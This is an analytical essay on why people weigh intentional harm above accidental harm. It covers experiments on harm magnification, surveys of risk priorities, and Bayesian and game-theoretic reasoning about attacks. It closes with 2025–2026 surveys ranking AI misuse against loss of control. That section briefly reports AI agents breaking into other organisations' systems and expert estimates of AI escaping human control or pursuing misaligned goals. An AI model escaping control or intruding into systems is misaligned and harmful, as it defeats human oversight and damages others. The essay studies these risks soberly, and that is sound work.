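Ames and Fiske thought that people exaggerate deliberate harm because they want to blame and punish someone, and more damage makes a stronger case. They measured this blame motivation by asking participants how much they wanted to blame, condemn and punish the person responsible. They then used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. It uses two equations:

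blame motivation = constant + a × intent

perceived harm = constant + c × intent + b × blame motivation

Intent is 1 if the story describes a deliberate act and 0 otherwise. The number a is the effect of intent on the wish to blame, and b is how much higher people rate the harm for each extra point of that wish. The total effect of intent on perceived harm is c + a × b, where a × b is the part that passes through blame and c is the rest. If a deliberate pay cut raises the wish to blame by 4 points, and each point goes with 5 more points of perceived harm, blame accounts for 20 points. If people rate deliberate harm 21 points higher overall, c is 1.

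Ames and Fiske reported that blame motivation fully mediated the effect of intent on perceived damage, meaning that they could not distinguish the direct effect of intent, the part that doesn't run through blame motivation, from zero. In a small study, that can happen even when the direct effect is fairly large.

The analysis cannot show that the wish to blame *caused* the higher estimates. Ames and Fiske randomly assigned who read about a deliberate act, so differences in blame or perceived harm between the groups can be attributed to the story, but they did not randomly assign the wish to blame. Participants may have first seen the harm as larger and then wanted more punishment because of it, as Cushman's work on outcomes would suggest. In an experiment by Patil and colleagues, people told to share the victim's pain punished accidents more harshly, though they did not think the accidents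 any more wrong. The gap between those two results fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it suggests that perceived harm increases punishment. A general dislike of the chief executive in Ames and Fiske's story could also have raised both the wish to blame and the harm estimates.

The river experiments cannot show whether people exaggerate intentional damage because they want to blame someone. *Making the Bad Seem Worse* points out that nobody was responsible for the lack of rain, so there was no blame to measure in that version. The evidence for blame motivation therefore comes from ratings, while the river experiments provide evidence of a factual error. A better test would change blame motivation directly, for example by telling half the participants that a court had already punished the man who diverted the river. If people exaggerate the damage to justify punishing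 him, those participants should give lower estimates than the others.

### Choosing to blame

The measure was also flawed because people can think that someone deserves blame without feeling any urge to give it. In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske (2015) therefore borrowed methods from research on animals. Animals can't report how much they want food, so researchers observe whether they choose it over something else and how hard they will work to get it.

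In one experiment, participants were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing the person responsible over other appealing tasks if the harm was intentional. In another, Ames and Fiske measured persistence in blaming by how much effort people made, how fast they worked and how long they continued.

These experiments are good evidence that intent makes people want to blame, since participants gave up something attractive to do so. This supports the first equation above. The second equation is still less well supported, because a person might work hard to blame someone and still add up the damage correctly.

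### Judges and attorneys

Judges have to separate the size of a loss from the guilt of whoever caused it, so we might expect them to resist harm magnification. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020) compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 other adults in Colombia and Argentina. The judges had worked in criminal law for an average of 19 years and the attorneys for 13.

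Each participant read 24 stories in which one character damaged another's property, injured them or killed them. The harm was deliberate in 12 stories and accidental in the other 12. After each story, the participant rated the wrongness of the act, the punishment it deserved and the severity of the harm, each on a scale from 1 to 9.

Each participant read only one version of each story, deliberate or accidental. If one story were about a fire and another about a fall, half the participants would read about a deliberate fire and an accidental fall, and the other half about an accidental fire and a deliberate fall. Both versions of a story had the same consequence, so the deliberate and accidental harms were identical across the whole sample. But the deliberate harms that any one person rated were different events from the accidental ones. This design allows a fair comparison of averages, and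 it kept participants from rating the same injury twice and noticing the repetition.

Ordinary adults, judges and attorneys all rated deliberate harms as more severe. Intent affected ratings of severity less than ratings of wrongness or punishment, but the effect was still large. Vivid description does not seem to explain this. Half the participants read gruesome accounts and half read plain ones. The gruesome language had no significant effect on severity ratings, but it did lead the ordinary adults, and only them, to rate the acts as more wrong.

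Judges and attorneys rated deliberate harms about as severely as everyone else did, but rated accidental harms as less severe. Baez and colleagues describe the professionals as less biased about accidents, but the professionals also showed a wider gap between their ratings of deliberate and accidental harm. We cannot tell which group was more accurate, because a death has no correct severity rating on a scale from 1 to 9. If identical harms should get identical ratings, legal experience did not help. Years of practice made no significant difference either.

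Part of the gap may not be an error. The severity question was about how harmful "the action" was, so some people may have partly rated the action instead of its result. Baez and colleagues also cite the idea that a deliberate attack does symbolic damage, such as humiliation or distress, as well as physical injury. Lawyers may have learned to look for this, which would explain why their ratings depended so much on intent. The sums of money in the river experiment left no room for symbolic damage, so that experiment, though small, is still the better evidence of a mistake.

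### How strong is the evidence?

More than one laboratory has found harm magnification. In 1990, outside research on risk, John Darley and Charles Huff had already found that people judge deliberate damage to property to cost more than accidental damage. Three decades later, Baez and colleagues found a similar effect in a study conducted in Spanish, mostly with professionals. Neither study repeated the river experiment. It would be worth repeating with several hundred people and a version in which the man diverts the river by accident.

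Research in other cultures mostly concerns how wrong people judge an act to be. Kupfer (2020) cites a comparison of eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, in which people generally judged intentional wrongs to be worse, though how much worse varied among the societies. The finding makes it more likely that people in many countries react to intent, but it does not show that they all overestimate the damage.

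The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that intent makes the same damage look larger, but they do not reliably show how much larger. A 39 per cent higher rating and a 79 per cent overestimate in dollars are not comparable, and each comes from a single story and fewer than a hundred people.

### From a man with a river to a foreign state

Ames and Fiske suggested that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism, compared with global warming and malnutrition, partly because intent makes the harm look larger. Their experiments support that conclusion only if we assume several things they did not test.

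Applying these findings to foreign adversaries assumes that people react to a hostile government as they react to an individual. The wrongdoers in these studies were individuals, such as a chief executive or a nurse, who harmed their own employees, patients or neighbours. Yonas (2025), in *Prioritizing Intent in Judgments of Intergroup and Intragroup Harms*, observes that moral psychologists rarely consider how such judgments work between groups. A foreign enemy might provoke a stronger wish to blame, or a weaker one if people can't picture a particular person who gave the order.

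The stories also stated what the wrongdoer intended, whereas officials have to guess, and attribution bias may lead them to suspect a rival too readily. Staples and Plaks (2024), in *Observers’ motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors’ intent*, found something similar within one society. In two studies with 1,451 people, they varied whether someone who caused a death had wanted it and whether that person had meant to cause it in the way it happened. When only one of these was true, participants judged members of stigmatised racial or political groups more harshly. If people judge foreign rivals in the same way, harm magnification could extend to acts that nobody clearly intended.

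We also have to assume that people exaggerate future harm as they exaggerate past harm. Participants estimated losses that had already happened, but a safety budget is for losses that may never happen. Before an attack, there is no harm to blame anyone for, although an official who already thinks of a rival as guilty might exaggerate the expected harm anyway. Governments can also use written damage estimates from several analysts, which should leave less room for exaggeration than a list that flashes by on a screen.

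Finally, a larger harm does not always attract more money. The Association for Psychological Science's *Donate to Help* describes experiments by Hanna Zagefka and colleagues in which people were less willing to give to disaster victims if humans had caused the disaster, for example because corrupt officials had built weak dams. Those officials did not intend to harm anyone, and donating after a disaster is different from spending to prevent one. Still, people can be less willing to help victims when someone is to blame for the disaster.

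Even if these assumptions hold, harm magnification would justify only a moderate difference in spending. Suppose the residents of the second chlorine town exaggerated the poisoner's harm as much as participants exaggerated the damage from the diverted river. Fifty deaths would seem like about 90, and the town would pay up to 1.8 times as much for a guard as the first town would pay for a valve. By comparison, even on a generous estimate of the lives it saved, American counterterrorism spending made sense only if the government valued each life at about twenty times the usual figure.

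## Whether the extra weight on intent is an error

Someone who wants more spent on preventing an attack than on preventing an equally deadly accident may have the facts wrong, or may have them right and care about something besides the number of deaths. The people who overestimated the damage from Ames and Fiske's diverted river made a factual mistake. It is much harder to find such a mistake in someone who knows that two dangers would kill equally many people and still wants the government to stop the murderer first.

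### Sunstein on neglected probabilities

Many scholars have assumed that public priorities go wrong because people misjudge risks. Soon after the September 2001 attacks, Cass Sunstein offered one version of this view, which he called *probability neglect*. When a possible outcome provokes strong emotions, he argued, people focus on how bad it would be and too little on how likely it is.

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

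| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People offered 18 times as much to avoid the likelier loss of money as to avoid the less likely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the likelier shock as the less likely one.

Sunstein's own experiment gave a less clear result. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average offer from $71 to $194 when the cancer was described plainly, and from $133 to $241 when it was described gruesomely. The proportional increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as Sunstein predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sunstein and Zeckhauser wrote in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011) that offers to avoid a vividly described cancer did not vary with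 a tenfold difference in risk. That fits the 2002 medians for the gruesome description, which were $100 at both risk levels, but not the averages.

The best evidence of a mistake about terrorism comes from a study of flight insurance that Sunstein cites. People offered to pay more for a policy that covered losses from "terrorism" than for one that covered losses from all causes. No preference about how to die can justify this, because the all-causes policy also covers terrorism.

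However, probability neglect does not depend on intent. In another study that Sunstein cites, people saw nuclear waste as a much greater threat than radon, a natural gas, even when the stated risks were identical. The gap in perceived threat was nearly as large as the gap produced by a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Nobody means to hurt anyone with nuclear waste, so fear alone could explain a strong reaction to terrorism.

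Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, added that fear is itself a harm, so a government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits exceed the costs. On this view, some spending can be worthwhile even if a mistake led the public to demand it.

### Friedman's survey of 100 risks

In *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2018), the Dartmouth political scientist Jeffrey Friedman argued that Americans' priorities reflect their values more than their mistakes. He surveyed 3,000 American adults online in June and July 2017 about 100 life-threatening risks. These included all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, and possible catastrophes such as nuclear war.

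Each person saw two randomly chosen risks at a time and answered a question about them, such as which had killed more Americans in the past year. Each person completed four sets of 15 comparisons, and the question for each set was drawn at random from nine. A risk's score on a question is the share of its comparisons in which people chose it. When asked which risk the federal government should spend more to reduce, people chose terrorism in 80 per cent of its comparisons, so its priority score is 0.80.

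People chose the deadlier risk 72 per cent of the time, and across the 100 risks perceived deaths correlated 0.82 with actual deaths (on a logarithmic scale). These are some of the resulting ranks, with 1 the highest:

| Risk | Spending priority | Perceived deaths | Actual deaths | Unfairness to victims | Government's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 51 | 73 | 2 | 2 |
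| Child abuse | 4 | 29 | 55 | 1 | 14 |
| Contaminated drinking water | 5 | 61 | 69 | 4 | 3 |
| Homicide | 15 | 9 | 28 | 10 | 17 |
| Smoking | 45 | 1 | 3 | 72 | 35 |
| Car accidents | 48 | 5 | 27 | 25 | 40 |
| Bicycle accidents | 96 | 54 | 63 | 92 | 93 |

People overestimated how many Americans terrorism killed, but they still thought it killed only about as many as bicycle accidents, which they ranked near the bottom for spending.

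Friedman then tested how well other scores predicted priority. Perceived harm alone accounted for about a third of the variation between risks. Adding how unfair a risk is to its victims and how much responsibility the government has for reducing it raised that to 83 per cent. The online supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action* gives the equation, which in rounded form is

priority = −0.07 + 0.29 × harm + 0.48 × unfairness + 0.37 × responsibility

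Terrorism scored 0.48 on harm, 0.84 on unfairness and 0.85 on responsibility, so the equation predicts a priority of 0.79, close to the actual 0.80. The equation that uses only harm predicts 0.49.

Contaminated drinking water ranked just below terrorism and child abuse, so people can give a problem high priority even when nobody intends the harm. The survey's closest equivalent to the two chlorine towns is biological terrorism and pandemics. People thought the two did about equally little harm (0.30 and 0.29), but biological terrorism scored 0.68 on priority and pandemics 0.59. Some of that gap may be extra weight on intent. However, people also thought biological terrorism was more likely to get worse (0.74 against 0.57), so they may have expected it to kill more people.

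### Are these settled values?

Friedman's results count against the idea that Americans want more counterterrorism because they think terrorists kill huge numbers of people. They are weaker evidence against Sunstein's claim that people ignore probabilities when they are afraid, even when they know them. Such people could rank causes of death correctly on one screen and ignore the ranking on the next. Friedman could reply that unfairness and responsibility predicted priorities better than worry did. But the risks people called unfair were mostly the ones that worried them (the correlation was 0.80), so it is hard to separate unfairness from worry.

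The survey may also understate how much people care about the size of a harm. When the equation also includes worry, disaster potential and several other variables, the weight on harm falls from 0.29 to 0.11 and is no longer statistically significant. Worry and disaster potential both rise with perceived harm, so their weights may include some of harm's influence.

Friedman acknowledged that the relationships are only correlations, and that voters may call a risk unfair to justify a policy they support for other reasons. The results held when he used only each person's first set of answers, so they are not explained by people trying to be consistent across questions. But a feeling about terrorism that many Americans share could still raise all of terrorism's scores.

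He asked another 500 respondents to explain their choices. In comparisons about unfairness, they said that a risk is "deliberately inflicted on its victims" 19 per cent of the time, less often than they mentioned victims' lack of control (34 per cent) or the number of people affected (30 per cent). But most of the 100 risks are diseases, accidents and natural hazards, and by a rough count only about a quarter of random pairs would include a violent one. Intent may therefore matter a good deal to people when it is present.

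It is also unclear how stable the priorities are. "Warfare" ranked 24th, but "land warfare" ranked 39th and "naval warfare" 76th, so the wording may matter. Pandemics ranked only 37th and artificial intelligence 88th, but both ranks have very likely changed since 2017. Americans also differ in their values. White respondents ranked lethal force by police 58th among spending priorities, while non-white respondents ranked it sixth.

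A government can't determine how much to spend from a ranking of risks, even a settled one. People who put terrorism third could want to pay slightly more to prevent a death from terrorism than one from cycling, or twenty times more, which is roughly what American counterterrorism spending required. Rankings also don't show how likely people think each harm is in absolute terms. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, asked 973 Americans in November 2001 for the probability of various harms over the next year. People's answers about terrorism depended on whether they lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, but their answers about routine risks did not. Living near the site might have been a good reason to expect more danger, but comparing risks in pairs would not show whether people's estimates were too high.

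### One release as evidence of another

An attack may justify more spending than an accident because of its signal potential, the warning it gives of more to come. How much more depends on what each event reveals about its cause. Suppose each chlorine town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a release in a given year, and each has just had one. The residents need to know whether the cause is still there. *Bayes' rule* gives the answer:

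P(lasting cause | release) = P(release | lasting cause) × P(lasting cause) ÷ P(release)

In the second town, the lasting cause would be a group that keeps trying to open the valve. Suppose that, before the attack, there was a 0.4 per cent chance that such a group existed, and that if it existed it would succeed in one year out of five. Without the group, the yearly chance of an attack was 1 in 5,000. The group therefore accounts for 0.004 × 0.2 = 0.0008 of the total chance of 0.001, so after one attack the residents should be 80 per cent sure that it exists. The chance of another attack next year is then about 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent.

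In the first town, the lasting cause would be a design fault that makes valves fail in one year out of five. Engineers tested the design well, so the chance of such a fault was only 0.05 per cent, and nearly all the risk came from ordinary wear. The same calculation gives:

| What happened | Chance of a lasting cause, before | After one release | Chance of a release next year | Expected deaths next year |
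|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack | 0.4% | 80% | 16% | 8 |
| A well-tested valve failed | 0.05% | 10% | 2% | 1 |
| A poorly tested valve failed | 0.4% | 80% | 16% | 8 |

The attack justifies eight times as much concern about next year as the failure of the well-tested valve, even with no extra weight on intent. But the failure of a poorly tested valve justifies as much concern as the attack. Real accidents can also be a reason to expect more harm. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after its flight-control software, acting on a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Airlines kept flying the model, and a second one crashed in much the same way less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people, although nobody meant to harm them.

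An attack can also be very weak evidence about the future. If the poisoner worked alone and is now in prison, the chance of another attack falls back to about 1 in 5,000. Without a guard, ten years without an attack would lower the chance that the group exists from 80 to about 30 per cent. If a guard stops half of the attacks, that chance falls only to about 58 per cent, though failed attempts would usually leave evidence.

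This argument works only after a release. Before one, both towns face a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and the second town's figure already includes the possibility of a determined group. Residents who gave the attack extra weight because the attacker might strike again would be counting the same deaths twice.

### Deterring people but not valves

Responding to an attack can also deter other attackers. If the second town catches and punishes the poisoner, someone in a third town may give up a similar plan. Replacing a worn valve does not keep other valves from wearing out. Spending to stop an attacker may therefore save more lives than a repair that prevents the same immediate harm.

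Deterrence only requires attackers to care whether they succeed, or about something else they could lose. The usual objection, which Trager treats as a key one in *Deterring Terrorism*, is that terrorists are irrational. But after airports installed metal detectors, terrorists hijacked fewer planes and carried out more kidnappings, so some of them do respond to obstacles. The example also shows the limits of deterrence, because they switched to another kind of violence.

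Governments can also deter some unintended harm. A fine can't change how a valve works, but it may persuade the company that makes valves to test them. Deterrence is therefore a reason to treat people's choices differently from mechanical failures, and both careless and malicious people can respond to it.

Some attackers also want a strong response. Sunstein thought terrorists understood that public fear can greatly exceed the harm they are likely to do. If an attacker aims to frighten a country into spending heavily, alarm may encourage the next attack. Reliable arrests and trials deter attacks better than heavy spending after a panic.

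### An attacker who changes target

An *adaptive adversary*, unlike a worn valve, studies a town's defences and changes target or method in response, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. An attacker may also invent a new method, so a government might reasonably prepare for worse than it would expect from the record. But the record can also be a poor guide when nobody intends harm, since new technology has no accident record and bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug.

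Adaptation also makes many defences less valuable. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, modelled a defender who divides limited resources among sites to protect them from a strategic adversary such as a terrorist group. In the simplest case, protecting one site does not make any other site safer.

In a hypothetical town, an attacker will strike whichever of two chlorine plants has the higher expected death toll. A successful attack would kill 50 people at the larger plant and 40 at the smaller, and an attack on either would succeed half the time. The attacker therefore chooses the larger, where the expected toll is 25 rather than 20. If the town hires a guard there who lowers the chance of success to 20 per cent, the expected toll at that plant falls by 15, to 10. But the attacker then switches to the smaller plant, where the expected toll is still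 20, so the guard saves only 5 lives on average.

The town does better if it divides the guard's time to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. If the protection at each plant is proportional to the hours spent there, the guard should spend about 63 per cent of the time at the larger plant. The expected toll is then about 15.6 at both, and the guard saves 9.4 lives. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, found that a defender who has to move first holds the attacker's best result as low as possible in equilibrium, even when the two sides value the sites differently. But the saving is still well short of 15 lives. If the danger at the larger plant were a faulty valve, a repair that lowered the risk by the same amount would save 15, because a fault does not move to the other plant.

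Powell also considered border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which avoid this problem because they protect every site at once if they succeed. In the example, an investigation that stopped half of all plots before the attacker chose a plant would save 12.5 lives. He also considered threats that are partly strategic and partly not, such as disease outbreaks, which can be natural or caused by bioterrorism. A laboratory that detects new infections is useful against both kinds of outbreak, whatever the terrorists decide to do. Zhuang and Bier (2007) proposed a similar model for dividing money between terrorism and natural disasters. They criticised the existing "all-hazards" approach, which favours protections that work against every kind of emergency, because it does not explicitly consider how terrorists will respond.

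Visible spending can help the attacker. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, described the dilemma of a defender who knows which sites are weak when the attacker does not. Guarding a weak site protects it but may also reveal that it is weak. An adaptive adversary is therefore a good reason to spend money differently and to be less sure of the result, but not always to spend more.

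### Separating reasons from mistakes

Repetition, deterrence and adaptation concern what will happen next, whereas harm magnification changes people's estimate of what has already happened. A resident who expects the offender to do it again may have a good reason to spend more on a guard, but not to raise their estimate of the damage already done.

A simple test is to give the accident whatever feature supposedly makes the attack worse. Suppose a resident wants extra money for the guard because the poisoner may return. If they would want the same for a valve that is equally likely to fail again, they are concerned about repetition and put no extra weight on intent. If they would still pay more to stop the poisoner after we match everything else, intent itself matters to them.

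That remaining preference may rest on a mistake about the damage or on a value. If it rests on a mistake, it should disappear when the resident sees the correct figures. It can persist if the resident thinks, for example, that murder wrongs its victims in a way that an accident does not. But they should accept that acting on the preference means losing other lives. As with the dangerous airbag, counting one kind of death as twice as bad is much easier to defend than counting it as 100 times as bad.

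### Working out what is left

Suppose a well-tested valve has failed in the first town and a poisoner has attacked the second. As calculated above, the chance of another release next year is 2 per cent in the first town and 16 per cent in the second, so the expected tolls are 1 and 8 deaths. Each town can buy a measure that halves its risk for that year. A better valve would prevent an expected 0.5 deaths in the first town, and a guard would prevent 4 in the second.

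Those 4 people include some who survive because the guard stops an attack and others who survive because the attacker sees the guard and gives up. Adding a bonus for deterring this attacker would therefore count some lives twice. The 4 does not include effects on other towns. Suppose the guard and the poisoner's trial discourage imitators who would have killed 2 people elsewhere, but the guard also leads the original attacker to switch targets and kill 1 person elsewhere. The net number of lives saved is then 4 + 2 − 1 = 5.

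At $7 million per life, the valve is worth $3.5 million and the guard $35 million. If the second town's residents ask for $70 million, they want to spend 20 times as much as the valve is worth:

20 = 8 (repetition) × 1.25 (effects on other towns) × 2 (unexplained)

Most of the apparent extra weight on intent has an ordinary explanation, but a factor of 2 remains unexplained. To find its source, the council could show the residents an accurate account of the damage and ask again. If they had exaggerated the damage as much as people did in the river experiment, and raised their request in proportion, the request should fall to about $39 million, which is close to what the guard is worth. If they still want $70 million, they are choosing to pay double to prevent a murder, and the extra $35 million could have saved five people from other causes.

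## How officials, experts and the public rank AI misuse and loss of control, 2025 to 2026

The council in the second chlorine town knew every probability and death toll, so it could work out how much of its residents' request depended on intent. Nobody has such figures for AI, so researchers have asked officials, specialists and voters which dangers worry them. Hostile use of AI came first in some of these surveys, but the order changed with the wording of the question and the answer choices.

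### The survey of 111 practitioners

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts in the United States between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The respondents included retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council, and 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

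Each respondent ranked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. These four appeared most often:

| Threat | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

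The last of these is the closest to loss of control, but it describes people gradually handing over decisions, so someone who worries about an AI agent suddenly breaking out of its limits might not have chosen it. Adversarial misuse is a broad option that would attract people who fear engineered viruses or hacking. It would probably have received a smaller share if the researchers had split it in two.

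Like Friedman's rankings, a top-three list doesn't show how close the options are, and some respondents may have placed ceding agency a close fourth. Few seem to have dismissed the danger. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. Answers varied widely, with the middle half between 15 and 75 per cent.

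The survey's median estimate of the probability of loss of control within ten years was 33 per cent, so half the respondents put it at or below one in three, and most thought it less likely than not. Summaries of the survey have misreported this result. The web page for the report, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, states that 33 per cent of respondents expected loss of control within ten years. In an account of the launch event, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen.

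### Catastrophe and acceptable risk

Respondents gave lower probabilities for a catastrophe, defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. About 26 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 40 per cent put it at 5 per cent or more. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 per cent. Respondents evidently did not expect most losses of control to kill millions of people.

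The catastrophe question covered deaths caused by AI, apparently without distinguishing intentional deaths from unintended ones. Deaths from a virus that a terrorist designed with AI would presumably count. The answers therefore can't show how much of the danger respondents attributed to misuse.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five per cent of respondents set the limit below 1 per cent, while 26 per cent set it at 5 per cent or more, including 12 per cent who would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more. Another 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a limit.

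The most widely advertised finding compares the two answers. Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their own limit. Only 56 people did so, and the percentages imply these numbers:

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

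The report's foreword attributes this view to "a majority of respondents", but the 34 people in the first two rows are less than a third of the 111. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimate could be slightly below their limit. Still, at least 25 experienced practitioners thought the country was running a greater risk than it should.

### Where practitioners feared accidents more

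Practitioners do not seem to simply care more about hostile threats, since they did not rank them first in every part of the survey. On the military use of AI, their top concern was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle, which 62 per cent put in their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorisation came second, and an adversary's AI eroding American technological superiority came third.

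The 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons were mostly specialists in defence or in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Asked to rank the risks AI poses to nuclear weapons systems, 62 per cent put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three. The same share chose *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, when there is little time to check it. In their written comments, they most feared accidental nuclear war, for example after an AI system misread data as an incoming attack. Across the whole survey, 96 per cent of practitioners agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

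These answers suggest that people don't always want to deal with enemies first, though the questions may have encouraged such answers. Someone asked what could go wrong with AI in America's own command systems will naturally think of errors. The dangers can also involve hostile intent. Some respondents worried that false data planted by an adversary could set off the mistaken warning, and commanders may feel they need faster decisions because a rival is making them. Even someone who gave much more weight to intentional harm could rank accidental nuclear war above a deliberate cyberattack because the war would kill far more people.

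Practitioners were also wary of AI on their own side. Given four combinations of autonomy and generality, only 10 per cent wanted the country to prioritise developing systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose. On speed versus safety, 38 per cent chose a balanced approach, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed.

### Who answered, and when

The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and respondents' own suggestions. This convenience sample probably overrepresents people who already considered AI an important policy problem, so its percentages don't estimate the views of American officials in general. Sixteen respondents answered in an interview, where they may have wanted to seem more thoughtful. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which can favour options near the top.

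The timing may also have affected the ranking. According to Tkeshelashvili, quoted by Mauro, the survey opened just after the announcement of Claude Mythos, an AI model that can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. Its developer, Anthropic, had restricted it to a vetted group of defenders, so the dangers of misuse were in the news. The survey closed before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Respondents might have ranked loss of control higher two months later, but nobody has published a repeat of the survey to test this.

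### The 272 experts

Specialists in AI risk ranked dangers differently depending on whether they rated them one at a time or chose among them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk between September and November 2025. They used a *Delphi study*, in which participants see the group's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can then revise their own.

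To rate a risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who gave the levels 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10 points would have a mean severity of

0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.4

and would be putting the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts gave these ratings only for risks they knew well. A separate question let everyone choose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most.

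Two of the categories differ mainly in whether a person must want the harm. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or goals that conflict with human ones. If no additional precautions were taken, experts thought the two about equally bad:

| | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chosen as a top-three concern |
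|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |

Weapons and cyberattacks led all 24 risks as a top concern, although the experts who rated the two categories considered them equally severe.

A similar change occurred with false information. AI that inadvertently spreads falsehoods ranked among the five most severe risks, but deliberate disinformation did not. When experts chose their top concerns, disinformation came third and inadvertent falsehoods dropped out of the top five.

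We would expect both changes if people gave intent extra weight when choosing for themselves what matters, but the evidence is thin. The two categories in the table differ by only a dozen or so experts. Specialists in each risk rated its severity, whereas everyone chose top concerns, so the two columns reflect different groups of people. Someone limited to three choices might also pick disinformation to represent a group of similar worries. The second most common concern was the concentration of power, which does not require an attack.

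AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with what people want, is the category closest to loss of control. Experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17 per cent, not far below the 21 per cent they gave for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming practical and affordable precautions, they lowered these estimates to 9 and 12 per cent respectively. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, so comparing the risks may be more useful than relying on the individual figures.

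### What voters were asked

Polls of Americans have often asked about hostile use and loss of control separately. *National Tracking Poll* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025), *2025 National AI Poll* (Cicero Institute, 2025) and *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) all asked about foreign misuse. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about both keeping AI under control and keeping it from adversaries.

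| Poll | What it asked, in shortened form | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | How likely is it that foreign actors will use AI to harm the United States? | 76% very or somewhat likely |
| Vigers and Lall | How likely are foreign governments to attack the United States with AI within two decades? | 87% at least somewhat likely |
| Cicero Institute | How concerned are you about foreign countries using AI to steal your personal information? | 65% very concerned |
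| Cicero Institute | How concerned are you about criminals using AI to make deceptive material? | 67% very concerned |
| AI Policy Institute | Should the most powerful AI systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% agree |
| AI Policy Institute | Is the risk of losing control serious, and should Congress ensure it is addressed? | 84% agree |
| AI Policy Institute | Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | 82% agree |
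| AI Policy Institute | Support for keeping AI from US adversaries | 77% of Democrats, 74% of Republicans |

The right-hand column combines answers to different questions, such as whether an attack is likely, whether money should be spent to prevent one, and whether a machine should have an off switch, so it should not be read as a ranking. The comparison within the AI Policy Institute's poll is fairer because the same people answered both questions. In that poll, controlling AI drew more support than keeping it from adversaries, the reverse of the practitioners' order. But an off switch sounds free, whereas keeping AI from adversaries may mean lost sales. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and the statement about Congress combined two claims, so voters could not agree with only one.

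The questions about foreign misuse also had problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation told 2,076 registered voters that adversaries could use AI for cyberattacks, espionage and attacks on infrastructure, then asked how likely such harm was. After several more questions about China and American security, it asked which AI issues the Trump administration should address. National security came first, with 63 per cent, and MacKenzie presented this as voters' top priority in *Poll*, the group's press release. But the list had no option for losing control of AI, so voters who feared that most could only write it in under "other".

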